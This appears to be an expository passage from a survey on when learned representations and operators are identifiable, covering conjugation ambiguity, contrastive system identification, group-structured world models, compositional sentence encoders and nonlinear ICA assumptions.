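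- If a turned both operations into the same one, then a(1 + 1) would equal a(1 · 1), so a would send 2 and 1 to the same number.
- If a swapped them, then a(1) = a(1 · 1) = a(1) + a(1), so a(1) would be 0, which is not positive.
- If each operation stays the same, then a(u + v) = a(u) + a(v), which for positive numbers means a(u) = cu. Since a(1) = a(1)², c = 1.

Only the identity is left, so someone who sees both operations can tell which is which.

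If we know the rules but not when each one acts, a different model can also fit equally well. Suppose one action, J, turns the plane a quarter-turn left and another, J⁻¹, turns it a quarter-turn right. If R is a reflection, then R J R = J⁻¹, so reflecting every state and swapping the labels "left" and "right" gives such a model.

### Two kinds of knowledge about an operator

Knowing an operator up to conjugation is different from knowing the coordinates up to its commutant. Conjugation determines which formulas for the operator are still possible, and once we choose a formula, the commutant determines which coordinate systems remain.

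The identity operator has the same formula in every linear coordinate system, because T I T⁻¹ = I for every T, so its formula gives no information about the coordinates. If J and R are known only up to a linear change of basis, there are infinitely many possible pairs of matrices T J T⁻¹ and T R T⁻¹, but choosing one pair fixes the linear coordinates up to a single scale factor. In general, if T and T′ both turn an operator into the same matrix, then T⁻¹T′ commutes with the operator. Choosing a formula and then an element of the commutant therefore accounts for all the linear freedom.

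The same distinction appears in the affine case. Suppose the learner in the example with offsets knows neither M nor the bᵢ, only that M stays the same while the offset changes. Ahuja and colleagues show that a is still affine under the same conditions, and that the learner's matrix is A M A⁻¹ for some unknown invertible A. This is the linear ambiguity of the previous section with an added shift, even though the readout is now nonlinear. If the learner knew M and the offsets, A would be the identity.

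Solutions equivalent in this sense can still respond differently when someone changes the hidden state. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a two-layer image generator. The first layer marks two points, and the second draws an eye at each. If both layers are invertible and the data determine the function they compute together, the only other solutions insert an invertible map after the first layer and undo it before the second.

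Stretching the first layer's pattern moves the eyes apart in the original generator, but it can produce different pictures in an alternative solution. For a one-dimensional version, Besserve and colleagues prove that two generators give the same family of stretched outputs only if their layers agree up to a constant factor, apart from their mean values. Predicting what stretching does therefore requires identifying the layers almost completely.

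### What random noise adds

A deterministic rule such as J doesn't let us compare distances in different parts of the space, but noise does if we can assume that it has the same known distribution everywhere. Ahuja and colleagues extend their theorem to random updates by requiring a ∘ m and m̃ ∘ a to have the same distribution instead of the same value.

They apply it to a state that moves from z to z + V, where the coordinates of V are independent and each has a density proportional to exp(−λ|v|^α). This is the Laplace distribution for α = 1 and the Gaussian for α = 2. If f is the density of V, a map a fits only if

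f(a(w) − a(z)) · |det Da(w)| = f(w − z) for all z and w,

where det Da(w) is the factor by which a changes volumes near w. Setting w = z shows that this factor has size 1 everywhere. (Ahuja and colleagues derive this from the distribution of the starting state, which they assume we know, but setting w = z makes that assumption unnecessary.) It follows that a leaves Σ|wᵢ − zᵢ|^α unchanged for every pair of points. For α ≥ 1 this amounts to preserving a distance, and by a theorem of Mazur and Ulam a must be affine.

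If α is not 2, the only possible changes of coordinates are reordering, sign flips and shifts, so an interpreter could name individual coordinates. With Gaussian noise (α = 2), the distance is Euclidean, so any rotation is also possible.

That system has no rule apart from the noise. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, allow an unknown and possibly nonlinear rule m, so that the state moves to m(z) plus Gaussian noise. They train an encoder and a model of the rule together to pick out the true next observation from a set of random ones, scoring each candidate by the squared distance between its encoding and the predicted state. With unlimited data and a perfect optimum, the encoder returns Lz + b for some invertible matrix L, and the learned rule is z → L m(L⁻¹(z − b)) + b. If m is a matrix A, the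 learned matrix is L A L⁻¹. L rescales the state so that the noise is equally large in all directions, then applies an unknown rotation or reflection.

This also makes it possible to distinguish addition from multiplication. The change z → eᶻ would turn noise of constant size into noise that grows in proportion to the state, which would violate the model's assumptions. But the conclusion depends on assuming that the noise has constant size in the coordinates we want to recover.

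González Laiz and colleagues tested the result on a million steps of a three-dimensional rotation, which they passed through a random nonlinear network into 50 dimensions. The best linear fit from the recovered states explained 99.0% of the variation in the true states. When they replaced the learned matrix with the identity, which assumes that the state stays where it is, this fell to 73.6%. The theory predicts this failure, because L A L⁻¹ can't be the identity unless A is.

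*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) covers encoders trained to predict the representation of the next observation, with representations constrained to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. If the true state is also Gaussian, the encoder recovers it up to an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection). The paper leaves open whether this training also recovers how an agent's actions affect the state.

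Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove that it does in the linear case. If the state moves to Az + Bu plus Gaussian noise, where u is the action, then every optimal solution encodes z as Qz. It also predicts that an encoded state y and action u lead to

Q A Qᵀ y + Q B u,

with the same Q. Two conditions rule out the alternatives.

The first concerns nonlinear encoders. The present state and action predict some share of the variance in each direction of the next state, and the smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.85, the condition holds, because no purely nonlinear function of the state can have a share above 0.81. If they are 0.9 and 0.7, a nonlinear function of the first coordinate might be easier to predict than the second coordinate, and the theorem does not apply.

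The second condition is that actions vary in every direction even when the state stays fixed. If the agent always chooses u = Kz, the data determine only the sum A + BK, so we cannot separate the system's own motion from the effect of the action.

### Learning group actions from transitions

A group is a set of reversible transformations that contains all their combinations and inverses. In 2018, Irina Higgins and colleagues used groups to define a disentangled representation. If the group splits into independent parts, such as horizontal and vertical movement, each part should change only its own portion of the representation. Applying a transformation before or after encoding should also give the same result. If every transformation acts on the hidden vectors as a matrix, the representation is linear.

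Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, prove that still images can't determine such an action. An object's colour could change in the order red, green, blue or red, blue, green, and both worlds would produce the same set of images. The learner therefore needs to see transitions, but the theorem doesn't show that transitions are sufficient to make the representation unique.

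On a grid whose opposite edges join up, a dot's position has two coordinates, but a linear disentangled representation of it needs four dimensions. A linear step on one real coordinate multiplies it by some number c. If N steps return the dot to its start, then cᴺ = 1, so c can only be 1 or −1, and the coordinate can distinguish at most two positions. With more positions than that, each direction of movement needs its own plane, in which a step is a rotation.

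If we know all these rotations, Ahuja and colleagues' theorem tells us what ambiguity remains. To simplify the calculation, we assume the dot can move any distance. A matrix that commutes with independent rotations of two planes can't mix the planes, and within each plane it has the form aI + bJ. We can therefore identify the planes but not the axes within them. Allowing nonlinear maps adds no ambiguity here, because the actions can take any encoded position to any other, so where a commuting map sends one position determines where it sends all the others.

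Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Homomorphism Autoencoder*, learn the matrices along with the encoder. Their network maps an arbitrary code for each action g to a matrix ρ(g). They train it to predict the encoded observation one and two steps ahead and to reconstruct the images. They prove that if both the prediction and reconstruction losses reach zero and the data cover all the actions, then the matrices compose as the actions do, with ρ(g₂g₁) = ρ(g₂)ρ(g₁). This holds because both matrices send the encoding of the first observation to the encoding of the last, and the encodings span the relevant space. The reconstruction loss is necessary because a constant encoder with ρ(g) = I also predicts perfectly.

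Any change of basis keeps both losses at zero, so the solution isn't unique, and Keurti and colleagues don't claim that it is. The ambiguity can be larger than a change of basis. In their experiment with images of a rotating toy rabbit, the network learned matrices with one block of size 3 and one of size 5. But we could also encode an orientation by the first two columns of its rotation matrix, since they determine the third. This gives two blocks of size 3 and also satisfies both losses. No change of basis converts an eight-dimensional operator into a six-dimensional one. Padding the smaller one with two constant coordinates doesn't help, because the matrix for a quarter-turn would then have trace 4 instead of 0. Only a nonlinear map between the two sets of encoded images relates the solutions.

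In another experiment, three shapes moved around the same grid, and the network represented each shape's positions on a separate surface. Since no action turns one shape into another, we could rotate one shape's encoding within its planes without affecting the losses. A heart and a square in the same place therefore need not have matching position coordinates. Keurti and colleagues obtained cleanly separated blocks for horizontal and vertical movement by penalising matrices that aren't block-diagonal, but they showed this only experimentally, without a proof.

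A trained network may learn a much simpler operator than its losses require. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder on images of a moving dot, along with one model that predicts the next hidden vector and another that recovers the action from two successive hidden vectors. The second model prevents the encoder from becoming constant. They prove that if prediction is exact, the learned operators compose in the same way as the actions. In the trained network, each action added a nearly constant vector to the hidden state, and almost all the variation lay in 2 of the 64 dimensions.

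Neither loss requires the operators to be translations. If both losses were zero, any nonlinear change of coordinates, with matching changes to the two models, would keep them at zero. Ivashkov and colleagues suggest that translation is an easy way to make the action recoverable. If so, the translations come from how this network trains, and another architecture or optimiser could lead to a different operator for the same data.

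## What does training on equivalent phrases leave undetermined?

Training a sentence encoder only on which phrases mean the same thing does not determine where the encoder places each meaning, how it would combine words it has never seen together, or whether it represents a toy gun as a kind of gun. A change of basis accounts for only part of this freedom.

A sentence encoder turns a word, phrase or definition into a single vector, so a search program can find texts with similar meanings by comparing their vectors. Mohr and colleagues trained such an encoder on synonyms and dictionary definitions and tested it on noun phrases. Their operator Φ combines the vectors for a modifier and a noun.

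### Five ways to modify a noun

Mohr and colleagues distinguish five types of modifier and allow a separate operator for each.

| Phrase | Type | What the phrase refers to |
|---|---|---|
| red car | Intersective | Things that are red and are cars |
| large ant | Subsective | Ants that are large for ants |
| electric car | Relational | Cars with an unstated relation to electricity (it powers them) |
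| alleged thief | Modal | People whom someone calls thieves, rightly or wrongly |
| toy gun | Privative | Things that look like guns but aren't guns |

Suppose a noun means the set of things it applies to. "Red" then also stands for a set, and the operator intersects the two sets. This doesn't work for every adjective, and *Compositionality and coercion in semantics* (Partee, 2007) shows why with an inference test. If Francis is a skillful surgeon and also a violinist, it doesn't follow that Francis is a skillful violinist. The inference does hold if "French" replaces "skillful". The operator for "skillful" has to return a subset of the noun's set, but which subset depends on the noun.

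Interpreting a relational modifier requires information that neither word supplies. An electric car runs on electricity, whereas a "community cup", one of the test phrases, belongs to a community. "Alleged" can pick out people both inside and outside the noun's set, and "toy" picks out only things outside it. Intersection can't produce either result, because everything it returns is inside the noun's set.

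Partee disputes the usual account of privative adjectives. The question "Is that gun real or fake?" would make little sense if fake guns weren't guns at all. She proposes that listeners widen "gun" to include imitations, and that "fake" then picks out a subset of that wider set. On her account, the operator for "toy" is subsective but acts on the widened meaning of the noun.

### The theorem and its proof

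Mohr and colleagues consider training that requires the vectors of equivalent expressions to be within a distance δ of each other, and the vectors of non-equivalent expressions to be more than δ apart. They prove that such training identifies the operators only up to transformations that preserve equivalence. The proof has three steps.

1. Take an invertible map T that keeps each encoded vector f(x) inside a ball of radius δ around the vectors of the expressions equivalent to x.
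2. Replace the encoder f with Tf. Equivalent expressions still have vectors within δ of each other, so the new encoder satisfies the same constraints.
3. Replace Φ with its conjugate T ∘ Φ ∘ (T⁻¹ × T⁻¹). If Φ returned exactly the old vector for each phrase, its conjugate returns exactly the new one.

The third step is correct, but the second needs a stronger condition, because two points in a ball of radius δ can be 2δ apart. On a line with δ = 1, two equivalent phrases at 0 and 1 lie in the ball of radius 1 around 0.5, and T could move them to −0.5 and 1.5, which are 2 apart. We can repair the step by requiring that T never increase distances within a class. The paper's example, rotating each class about the centre of its ball, meets this condition.

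Such a T is generally not linear, and the theorem doesn't imply that it is. For example, T could rotate every point within δ of a class's centre by 90 degrees about that centre, with the angle falling steadily to zero between δ and 2δ. If the balls of radius 2δ around the centres don't overlap, doing this around every centre gives a single invertible map. A linear T is much more constrained. If the centres include a basis of vectors that are long compared with δ and point in well-separated directions, a linear map that barely moves any of these vectors must be close to the identity.

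The proof gives a family of alternatives but doesn't show that there are no others. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees preserves all distances, so it satisfies every constraint, but it moves most classes far outside their original balls. Some alternatives don't have the form Tf. One encoder might give "physician" and "doctor" the same vector, while another gives them slightly different vectors. Both satisfy the constraints, but no T turns the first encoder into the second, because a function can't map one vector to two different vectors. To prove the family is complete, we would have to start from two arbitrary solutions and construct the T between them, as the uniqueness proof for minimal linear systems does.

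As with a change of basis, the error depends on T. If Φ misses its target by ε, its conjugate can miss by up to Lε, where L is the largest factor by which T stretches short distances. L is 1 for a rotation of the whole space and about 3.4 for the quarter-turn that tapers off. The theorem doesn't limit L, because it restricts T only at encoded vectors, and the output of an inexact Φ usually isn't an encoded vector. T could therefore leave every encoded vector in place and still move an output from 0.1 away from its target to 10 away.

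Finally, nothing restricts Φ on unobserved pairs. The training loss doesn't contain Φ, so we fit an operator to the encoder's vectors afterward. Mohr and colleagues prove that such an operator exists by building a lookup table over the observed pairs. If "red door" isn't among them, one operator could return the vector for "car" and another the vector for "door". No T that leaves the encoder unchanged converts the first operator into the second.

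The lookup table also weakens the claim that some types of modifier are harder to represent than others. If different word pairs have different vectors and paraphrases lie within δ of each other, the table's error is at most δ for every type, including privative modifiers. Mohr and colleagues argue in a further theorem that ε must grow from intersective to privative modifiers, but this can hold only if we restrict Φ, for instance by requiring it to keep each phrase close to its noun.

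### When labels leave the type of operator open

Mohr and colleagues conclude from their theorem that whether a phrase works by intersection or by exclusion can't be determined from equivalence labels alone. Conjugation by a change of basis doesn't establish this conclusion, because it preserves properties such as whether applying a modifier twice has the same effect as applying it once.

A different argument does support the conclusion for some sets of labels. In one possible world, the guns are objects a and b, and the only toy gun is b. In another, the only gun is a, and the only toy gun is b. In both worlds, "toy gun" and "imitation gun" mean the same thing and "gun" means something else. The labels for these three expressions are therefore the same in both worlds, although "toy" is subsective in the first and privative in the second.

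More equivalence labels can determine whether toy guns are guns. A set A lies inside a set B exactly when the intersection of A and B is A. In the first world, "toy gun that is a gun" is equivalent to "toy gun", but in the second it describes nothing. Equivalence labels can therefore express which phrases imply which others if they cover phrases of this kind. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only distinctions that the labels don't express.

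### What the experiment found

Mohr and colleagues started from all-mpnet-base-v2, a public encoder already trained on a billion sentence pairs. They trained it further on pairs from a collection of 3.3 million synonyms and definitions from WordNet and Wiktionary. This training ran for 8,000 steps with batches of 16, so it can't have covered the whole collection.

The main loss rewards the encoder for scoring an expression's true partner above the other candidates in the batch. Most versions also used hard negatives, which are definitions made wrong by a simple rule, such as inserting "not". This supervision is stricter than the theorem assumes. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so rotating the whole space never changes the loss, but rotating one class inside its ball usually does.

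After the extra training, the share of terms whose correct definition was among the ten best matches rose from 55.2% to 65.4%. On 4,000 pairs of noun phrases and paraphrases, the same measure fell from 70.4% to 65.6%. The next table shows how often the correct paraphrase came first.

| Modifier type | Before training | Trained with hard negatives | Trained without hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
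| Intersective | 33.2% | 40.3% | 37.7% |
| Subsective | 22.9% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| Relational | 35.6% | 19.4% | 27.1% |
| Modal | 19.4% | 19.6% | 18.8% |
| Privative | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% |

Mohr and colleagues explain the pattern by how well the training suits each type of phrase. Synonyms and definitions indicate which expressions refer to the same things. This helps when a phrase refers to a subset of the things its noun refers to, but not when the phrase depends on an unstated relation or on what someone alleges.

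These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it. If training leaves the relational operator undetermined, an encoder that already handles relational phrases well may keep doing so, and the theorem doesn't predict a fall from 35.6% to 19.4%. Equivalence labels can't explain the whole fall either, because it was only about half as large without hard negatives. Hard negatives may not be the only cause of that difference, since the two trained versions also combine the network's layers differently. Relational phrases were the easiest type before training, which also contradicts the predicted order of difficulty if retrieval is a fair guide to ε.

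The experimenters never fitted Φ or measured ε, and they trained each version only once. Non-uniqueness means that solutions can differ, so a direct test would train several encoders, fit an operator for each modifier type in each, and check whether a single T relates the results.

The benchmark also makes it hard to compare types, because it counts only one paraphrase per phrase as correct. The trained encoder ranked "purported culprit" first for "alleged culprit", which was scored as wrong. For "clean plate", it ranked "clean dish" above the official answer, "free of dirt plate".

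Another comparison in the study comes closer to showing two solutions that fit the same equivalences. Two versions of the model differed only in whether their training used hard negatives. They ranked the right definition in their top ten about equally often (65.1% with hard negatives, 65.7% without). But on a test of telling definitions from their negations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the version with hard negatives scored 0.984 and the other 0.528. Training on equivalent pairs had left this distinction almost entirely undetermined. The high score is weaker evidence about how the model handles negation in general, because the test and the training used the same rule for inserting "not".

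### What a predictor determines about its representation

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general condition for when a predictor's outputs determine a property of its representation. Suppose a predictor computes a representation h(x) and then applies a function c, called the head. Many pairs (h, c) can compute the same predictor, and together they form its fiber. The predictor determines a property of h exactly when that property is the same for every permitted pair in the fiber.

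If the property is the same for every pair in a fiber, we can determine it from any pair that computes the predictor. If two pairs in a fiber differ in the property, no rule based only on the predictor can be right about both.

The condition often fails because a representation can carry unused information, such as the count of b's that the earlier counter's readout did not use. For any function q of the input, we can replace h(x) with (h(x), q(x)) and keep a head that does not use q. In one of Sevetlidis's demonstrations, q was a label for an image's style, such as photograph or drawing. Adding q raised the accuracy with which a probe, a simple model trained to decode information from the representation, identified the style from 66.7% to 100%. This result follows from the construction. An encoder could store each modifier's type in the same way.

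The criterion also gives positive results when we permit fewer pairs. If the head never gives two different representations the same output, then two phrases have the same vector exactly when they lead to the same output. For cosine scores, suppose that two encoders, f and f′, produce unit vectors and give the same score to every pair of expressions. The squared length of a combination Σ αᵢ f(xᵢ) is Σ αᵢ αⱼ f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ), which depends on the encoder only through the scores, so the same combination of the vectors f′(xᵢ) has the same length. Sending f(x) to f′(x) therefore defines a linear map that preserves lengths.

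All the scores therefore determine the encoder up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves ε unchanged. But the two versions with similar retrieval and very different results on negation show that the equivalence labels don't determine all the scores.

Sevetlidis also trained image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds, using five methods with ten seeds each. Average accuracy ranged only from 87.7% to 89.0%, but the effective number of dimensions in the representations was about 36 after ordinary training and about 2 after two methods that limit the information in the representation. The classifiers didn't all make the same predictions, since their accuracy on the hardest group of images ranged from 54.5% to 63.1%. The experiment therefore shows that similar accuracy permits very different representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

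### Labels that would separate the operators

Labels recording what each phrase implies would separate several of the types. A red car and an electric car are both cars, and a large ant is an ant, but a toy gun isn't a gun, and an alleged thief may or may not be a thief. Partee's test with a second noun then separates "French" from "skillful". Whoever writes the labels has to decide whether "gun" includes imitations, since on Partee's account a toy gun is a gun in the wider sense of the word.

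Implication doesn't determine which relation a relational phrase involves. Learning the relation requires labels that name it, such as "powered by" for "electric car" and "owned by" for "community cup". Mohr and colleagues write that such labels don't yet exist at scale.

Training on examples from the target task helped. When the task was to match questions to the names of database properties, such as "deathPlace", the encoder trained on dictionaries ranked the right name in its top ten for 64.9% of 245 questions. An encoder with 300 steps of training on this task reached 84.5%. This improvement doesn't show that the encoder learned a separate operator for each relation.

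Cosine similarity gives the same score in both directions, so it can't express by itself that "large ant" implies "ant" but not the reverse. A model would need a second head that takes the two vectors in order. To predict labels for unlabelled phrases, we would also have to restrict Φ, for instance by making each modifier a matrix that acts on the noun's vector, and test it on new combinations. Even then, the labels wouldn't fix the basis if the head can be any function, though they would distinguish a subsective operator from a privative one.

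## Which assumptions let nonlinear ICA and disentanglement methods recover the underlying factors?

By Comon's theorem, independence is enough to recover the factors of a linear mixture if at most one is Gaussian. If the mixing can be any invertible function, independence alone is never enough. Researchers have found further assumptions that make recovery possible, some about how the factors vary across times, classes or pairs of observations, and others about how the factors affect what we observe.

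As before, we observe x = g(z), where z is a vector of unknown factors, such as the position and colour of an object, and g is the decoder. Disentanglement now means that each factor changes only its own coordinate of the representation. To apply the theorems to a language model, we treat its activation vectors as x and assume that properties of the text are the factors that generate them. If we know the factors up to permutation and scaling, we also know which of them an operator combines.

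### Linear mixtures

Suppose x = Mz, where M is an unknown invertible matrix and the factors z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear map computed from the data can make the observed coordinates uncorrelated with unit variance. The result is Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q, so variances and correlations determine the factors only up to a rotation or reflection.

If the factors are independent standard Gaussians, their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + … + z_d²)/2). This depends only on the length of z, so the coordinates of Qz are also independent standard Gaussians for every orthogonal matrix Q, and no amount of data can determine Q.

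Non-Gaussian distributions do reveal the rotation. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is 0 for a Gaussian. If z₁ and z₂ both have excess kurtosis K, then cos θ·z₁ + sin θ·z₂ has excess kurtosis K(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). For uniform factors, K = −1.2. A direction halfway between the two factors has excess kurtosis −0.6, and only the factors' own directions reach −1.2, so we can find the factors by looking for the most extreme value. For Gaussian factors, K = 0, so every direction has the same excess kurtosis.

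The data can refute these assumptions, because a nonlinear mixture may have no set of independent directions. For a language model, linearity is more plausible than independence, which is doubtful because properties of text such as topic and vocabulary tend to occur together.

### Independent coordinates that mix the factors

In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed how to turn any continuous observations into independent coordinates, whether or not these are the true factors. For two observed coordinates, the construction is

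y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The first new coordinate, y₁, is the rank of x₁ among all observations, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The second, y₂, is the rank of x₂ among observations with the same x₁. Because y₂ is uniform for every value of x₁, it is independent of y₁.

For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that we observe their sum and their difference. When the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

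y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2, y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂).

The factors 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.32 and 0.25. The new coordinates are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both true factors. Linear ICA would recover z₁ and z₂ from the same data, so the wrong solution appears only because we allow nonlinear unmixing.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related theorem about disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged but make each new coordinate depend on all the old ones almost everywhere.

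We can build such a map by converting each factor to its rank and then to a standard Gaussian value, rotating the Gaussian vector, and undoing the two conversions. With two uniform factors and a 45-degree rotation, (0.5, 0.5) stays fixed but (0.84, 0.5) goes to about (0.76, 0.76), so changing one factor changes both new coordinates. A decoder that first undoes the map produces the same distribution of observations, so a learner who sees only x can't tell which set of factors is the true one.

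Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns arbitrary decoders, and that real data might have structure that a learning method can exploit. They tested this by training 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. All six methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns an encoder and a decoder together and pushes the codes towards a simple prior distribution. Each method also encouraged disentangled codes in its own way.

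The random seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The experimenters also found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without access to the true factors, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean, which researchers normally use as the representation, and then samples a code around it. Stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes less correlated, but in most methods it made the means more correlated.

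The experiment shows that the inductive biases of six prominent methods (their built-in preferences for some solutions over others) were too weak or too unreliable to make up for the missing information. Every model had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions, so a better inductive bias might still succeed.

### Observing a second variable

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that we observe a second variable u along with x, such as a class label or the time. The factors are independent once we know u, but their distributions change with u. Their model, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, gives the factors the density

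log p(z|u) = Σᵢ [log Qᵢ(zᵢ) + Tᵢ(zᵢ)·λᵢ(u)] − log Z(u).

Each Tᵢ is a fixed list of k functions of one factor, weighted by the numbers λᵢ(u). For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both change, Tᵢ(zᵢ) = (zᵢ, zᵢ²) and k = 2.

The variability condition requires nk + 1 values of u, where n is the number of factors, for which the differences λ(uⱼ) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent. The proof derives a linear relation from this condition, then uses the form of T to remove the mixing. We leave out observation noise for simplicity.

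1. Suppose that two models give the same distribution of x for every u. For a given x, let z be the factors in the first model and ẑ those in the second. Then log p(z|u) + V(x) = log p̂(ẑ|u) + V̂(x), where V and V̂ account for how much each decoder stretches volumes.
2. Subtract this equation at u₀ from the same equation at uⱼ. The terms V, V̂ and Q disappear because they don't depend on u. What remains is T(z)·(λ(uⱼ) − λ(u₀)) = T̂(ẑ)·(λ̂(uⱼ) − λ̂(u₀)) + a constant.
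3. There are nk such equations. By the variability condition, the matrix that multiplies T(z) is invertible, so T(z) = A T̂(ẑ) + c for some matrix A. For Gaussian factors, A must be invertible too, because no linear combination of the functions zᵢ and zᵢ² is constant.
4. For Gaussian factors with changing means and variances, step 3 says that zᵢ = Σⱼ (aⱼẑⱼ + bⱼẑⱼ²) + c, and that zᵢ² is also a combination of the ẑⱼ and ẑⱼ² with no other terms. Squaring the first formula must therefore give the second. The square contains bⱼ²ẑⱼ⁴, so every bⱼ is 0. It also contains 2aⱼaₖẑⱼẑₖ, so at most one aⱼ is non-zero.

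This leaves zᵢ = aⱼẑⱼ + c, a permutation with scaling and a shift. For other distributions, Khemakhem and colleagues often recover each factor only up to its own, possibly nonlinear, function. Each coordinate then still corresponds to one factor, but operators that were linear in the factors may no longer be linear.

Step 4 fails if only the means change. With unit variances, T(z) = z, and the proof establishes only a linear relation between the true and recovered factors. The coordinates remain ambiguous because rotating a Gaussian vector with covariance I changes its mean but leaves its coordinates independent with unit variance. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes iVAE with this prior. A researcher who uses it can't identify individual coordinates from the iVAE theorem alone.

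Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) gave the first result of this kind in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They train a classifier to tell which segment of a time series an observation came from. An ideal classifier's log-odds between two segments equal the difference of log densities in step 2, apart from a constant. Its last hidden layer can therefore recover T(z) up to a linear map. Linear ICA then resolves that map, again leaving a separate function of each factor.

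These assumptions are partly testable from data. For any one value of u, some nonlinear map makes the coordinates independent, but the model requires a single map that works for every value of u, and such a map may not exist. If a Gaussian model fits and its λ̂ differences are linearly independent, the equations in step 2 imply that the true differences are too. This check assumes that the true factors are conditionally independent and Gaussian.

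For a language model, u could be the language or genre of a text. But recovering 4,096 Gaussian factors whose means and variances change with u would require 8,193 values of u, and properties such as tense and person probably wouldn't be independent even within a single genre.

### Pairs of similar observations

Contrastive training replaces the second variable with a second observation. The true partner of x can be, for example, the next observation in a sequence, as in the work of González Laiz and colleagues, or another view of the same object. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) relates this training to nonlinear ICA. The basic argument is short if the factors z are uniform on a unit sphere and the partner z′ of z has density proportional to exp(κ z·z′).

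With unlimited data, the best score for a pair is log p(x′|x) − log p(x′), up to a term c(x) that depends only on x. If the encoder f produces unit vectors and scores pairs by κ f(x)·f(x′), then at the optimum

κ f(x)·f(x′) = κ z·z′ + c(x).

Setting x′ = x gives c(x) = 0. The encoder therefore preserves every dot product between factor vectors, leaving only a rotation or reflection undetermined, as with the cosine scores of sentence encoders. To identify individual coordinates, we need a similarity measure that isn't rotationally symmetric, just as Laplace noise, unlike Gaussian noise, determined the axes of a moving state.

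The same calculation shows that two optimal encoders agree up to a rotation, which we can test by training twice. It is harder to test whether either encoder matches the true factors, because the encoder's own coordinates satisfy the assumption about partners as well as any others do. For text, we would have to assume that partners vary in the same way around every meaning, but some sentences have many close paraphrases and others have few.

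### Sparse changes and interventions

Assuming that each event affects only a few factors often rules out a remaining rotation. Suppose two factors change over time by the matrix A = diag(0.9, 0.5), so each depends only on its own past. After a 45-degree rotation, the matrix becomes [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]], which has four non-zero entries instead of two. Choosing the sparsest matrix therefore recovers the original axes. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) develops this idea into theorems on nonlinear ICA. But if the factors change by a quarter-turn, sparsity can't identify the axes, because the quarter-turn's matrix stays the same after a 45-degree rotation.

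A preference for sparsity can also select the wrong factors. If two Gaussian factors have unit variances, and one class shifts their means by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1), then rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each class shift only one coordinate. The sparsest solution therefore mixes the true factors equally. An observer can't check how sparse the true process is, because they can count non-zero entries only in the fitted model.

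Sparse structure may also identify groups of factors without separating the factors within each group. In *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023) study hidden vectors arranged in layers, where each vector has at least two children that depend on no other variable in the graph. They recover the graph and, up to an invertible map, each hidden vector, but note that separating a vector's components takes further assumptions, such as several distributions or more sparsity.

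Interventions on the process that generates the data can isolate a factor more directly. If we already know that ẑ = Az + c, we can collect data in which an intervention holds z₁ fixed while the other factors vary in every direction. Exactly one direction of ẑ then has zero variance, and the coordinate along it equals z₁ up to scale and shift. This identifies z₁ without assuming that the factors are independent.

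For a language model, this would mean writing texts that share one property and vary in every other, then looking for a direction along which the activations barely vary. But fixing the tense, for example, tends to restrict adverbs and topics too, and any property the texts share by accident would give another constant direction.

### Factors that act separately on the observations

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) defines factors by what each one does to the observations. It assumes that every combination of factors is possible, but makes no assumption about how often each combination occurs. A factor can be a block of numbers, such as the position and colour of one object, and the theorems recover it up to an invertible map within the block. The paper proposes several conditions, which the next table applies to images.

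| Type | Condition | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| D | No pixel depends on two factors | Occlusion, shadows, reflections, transparency |
| M | Factors may share pixels, but no coordinate's set of pixels contains that of a coordinate from another factor | An object visible only through its reflection |
| S | Mixing the factors always increases the number of non-zero derivatives | Large overlaps; for one-number factors, only if more than half the affected pixels are shared |
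| H₂ | The image is a sum of one contribution per factor | Usually occlusion, shadows and reflections |

The proof for type D shows the common pattern. Suppose that there are two one-number factors, and let g₁ and g₂ be the derivatives of the observation with respect to each. A second decoder that fits the same observations has derivatives b₁₁g₁ + b₂₁g₂ and b₁₂g₁ + b₂₂g₂, where B is the derivative of the map between the two sets of factors. If the second decoder also satisfies type D, multiplying these vectors entry by entry must give zero. Since g₁ and g₂ share no non-zero entries, this means that

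b₁₁b₁₂ = 0 and b₂₁b₂₂ = 0.

B is invertible, so it has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. Each new coordinate therefore depends on only one factor near any given point. Another theorem extends this to the whole space if, among other conditions, the space of factors is connected and has no holes.

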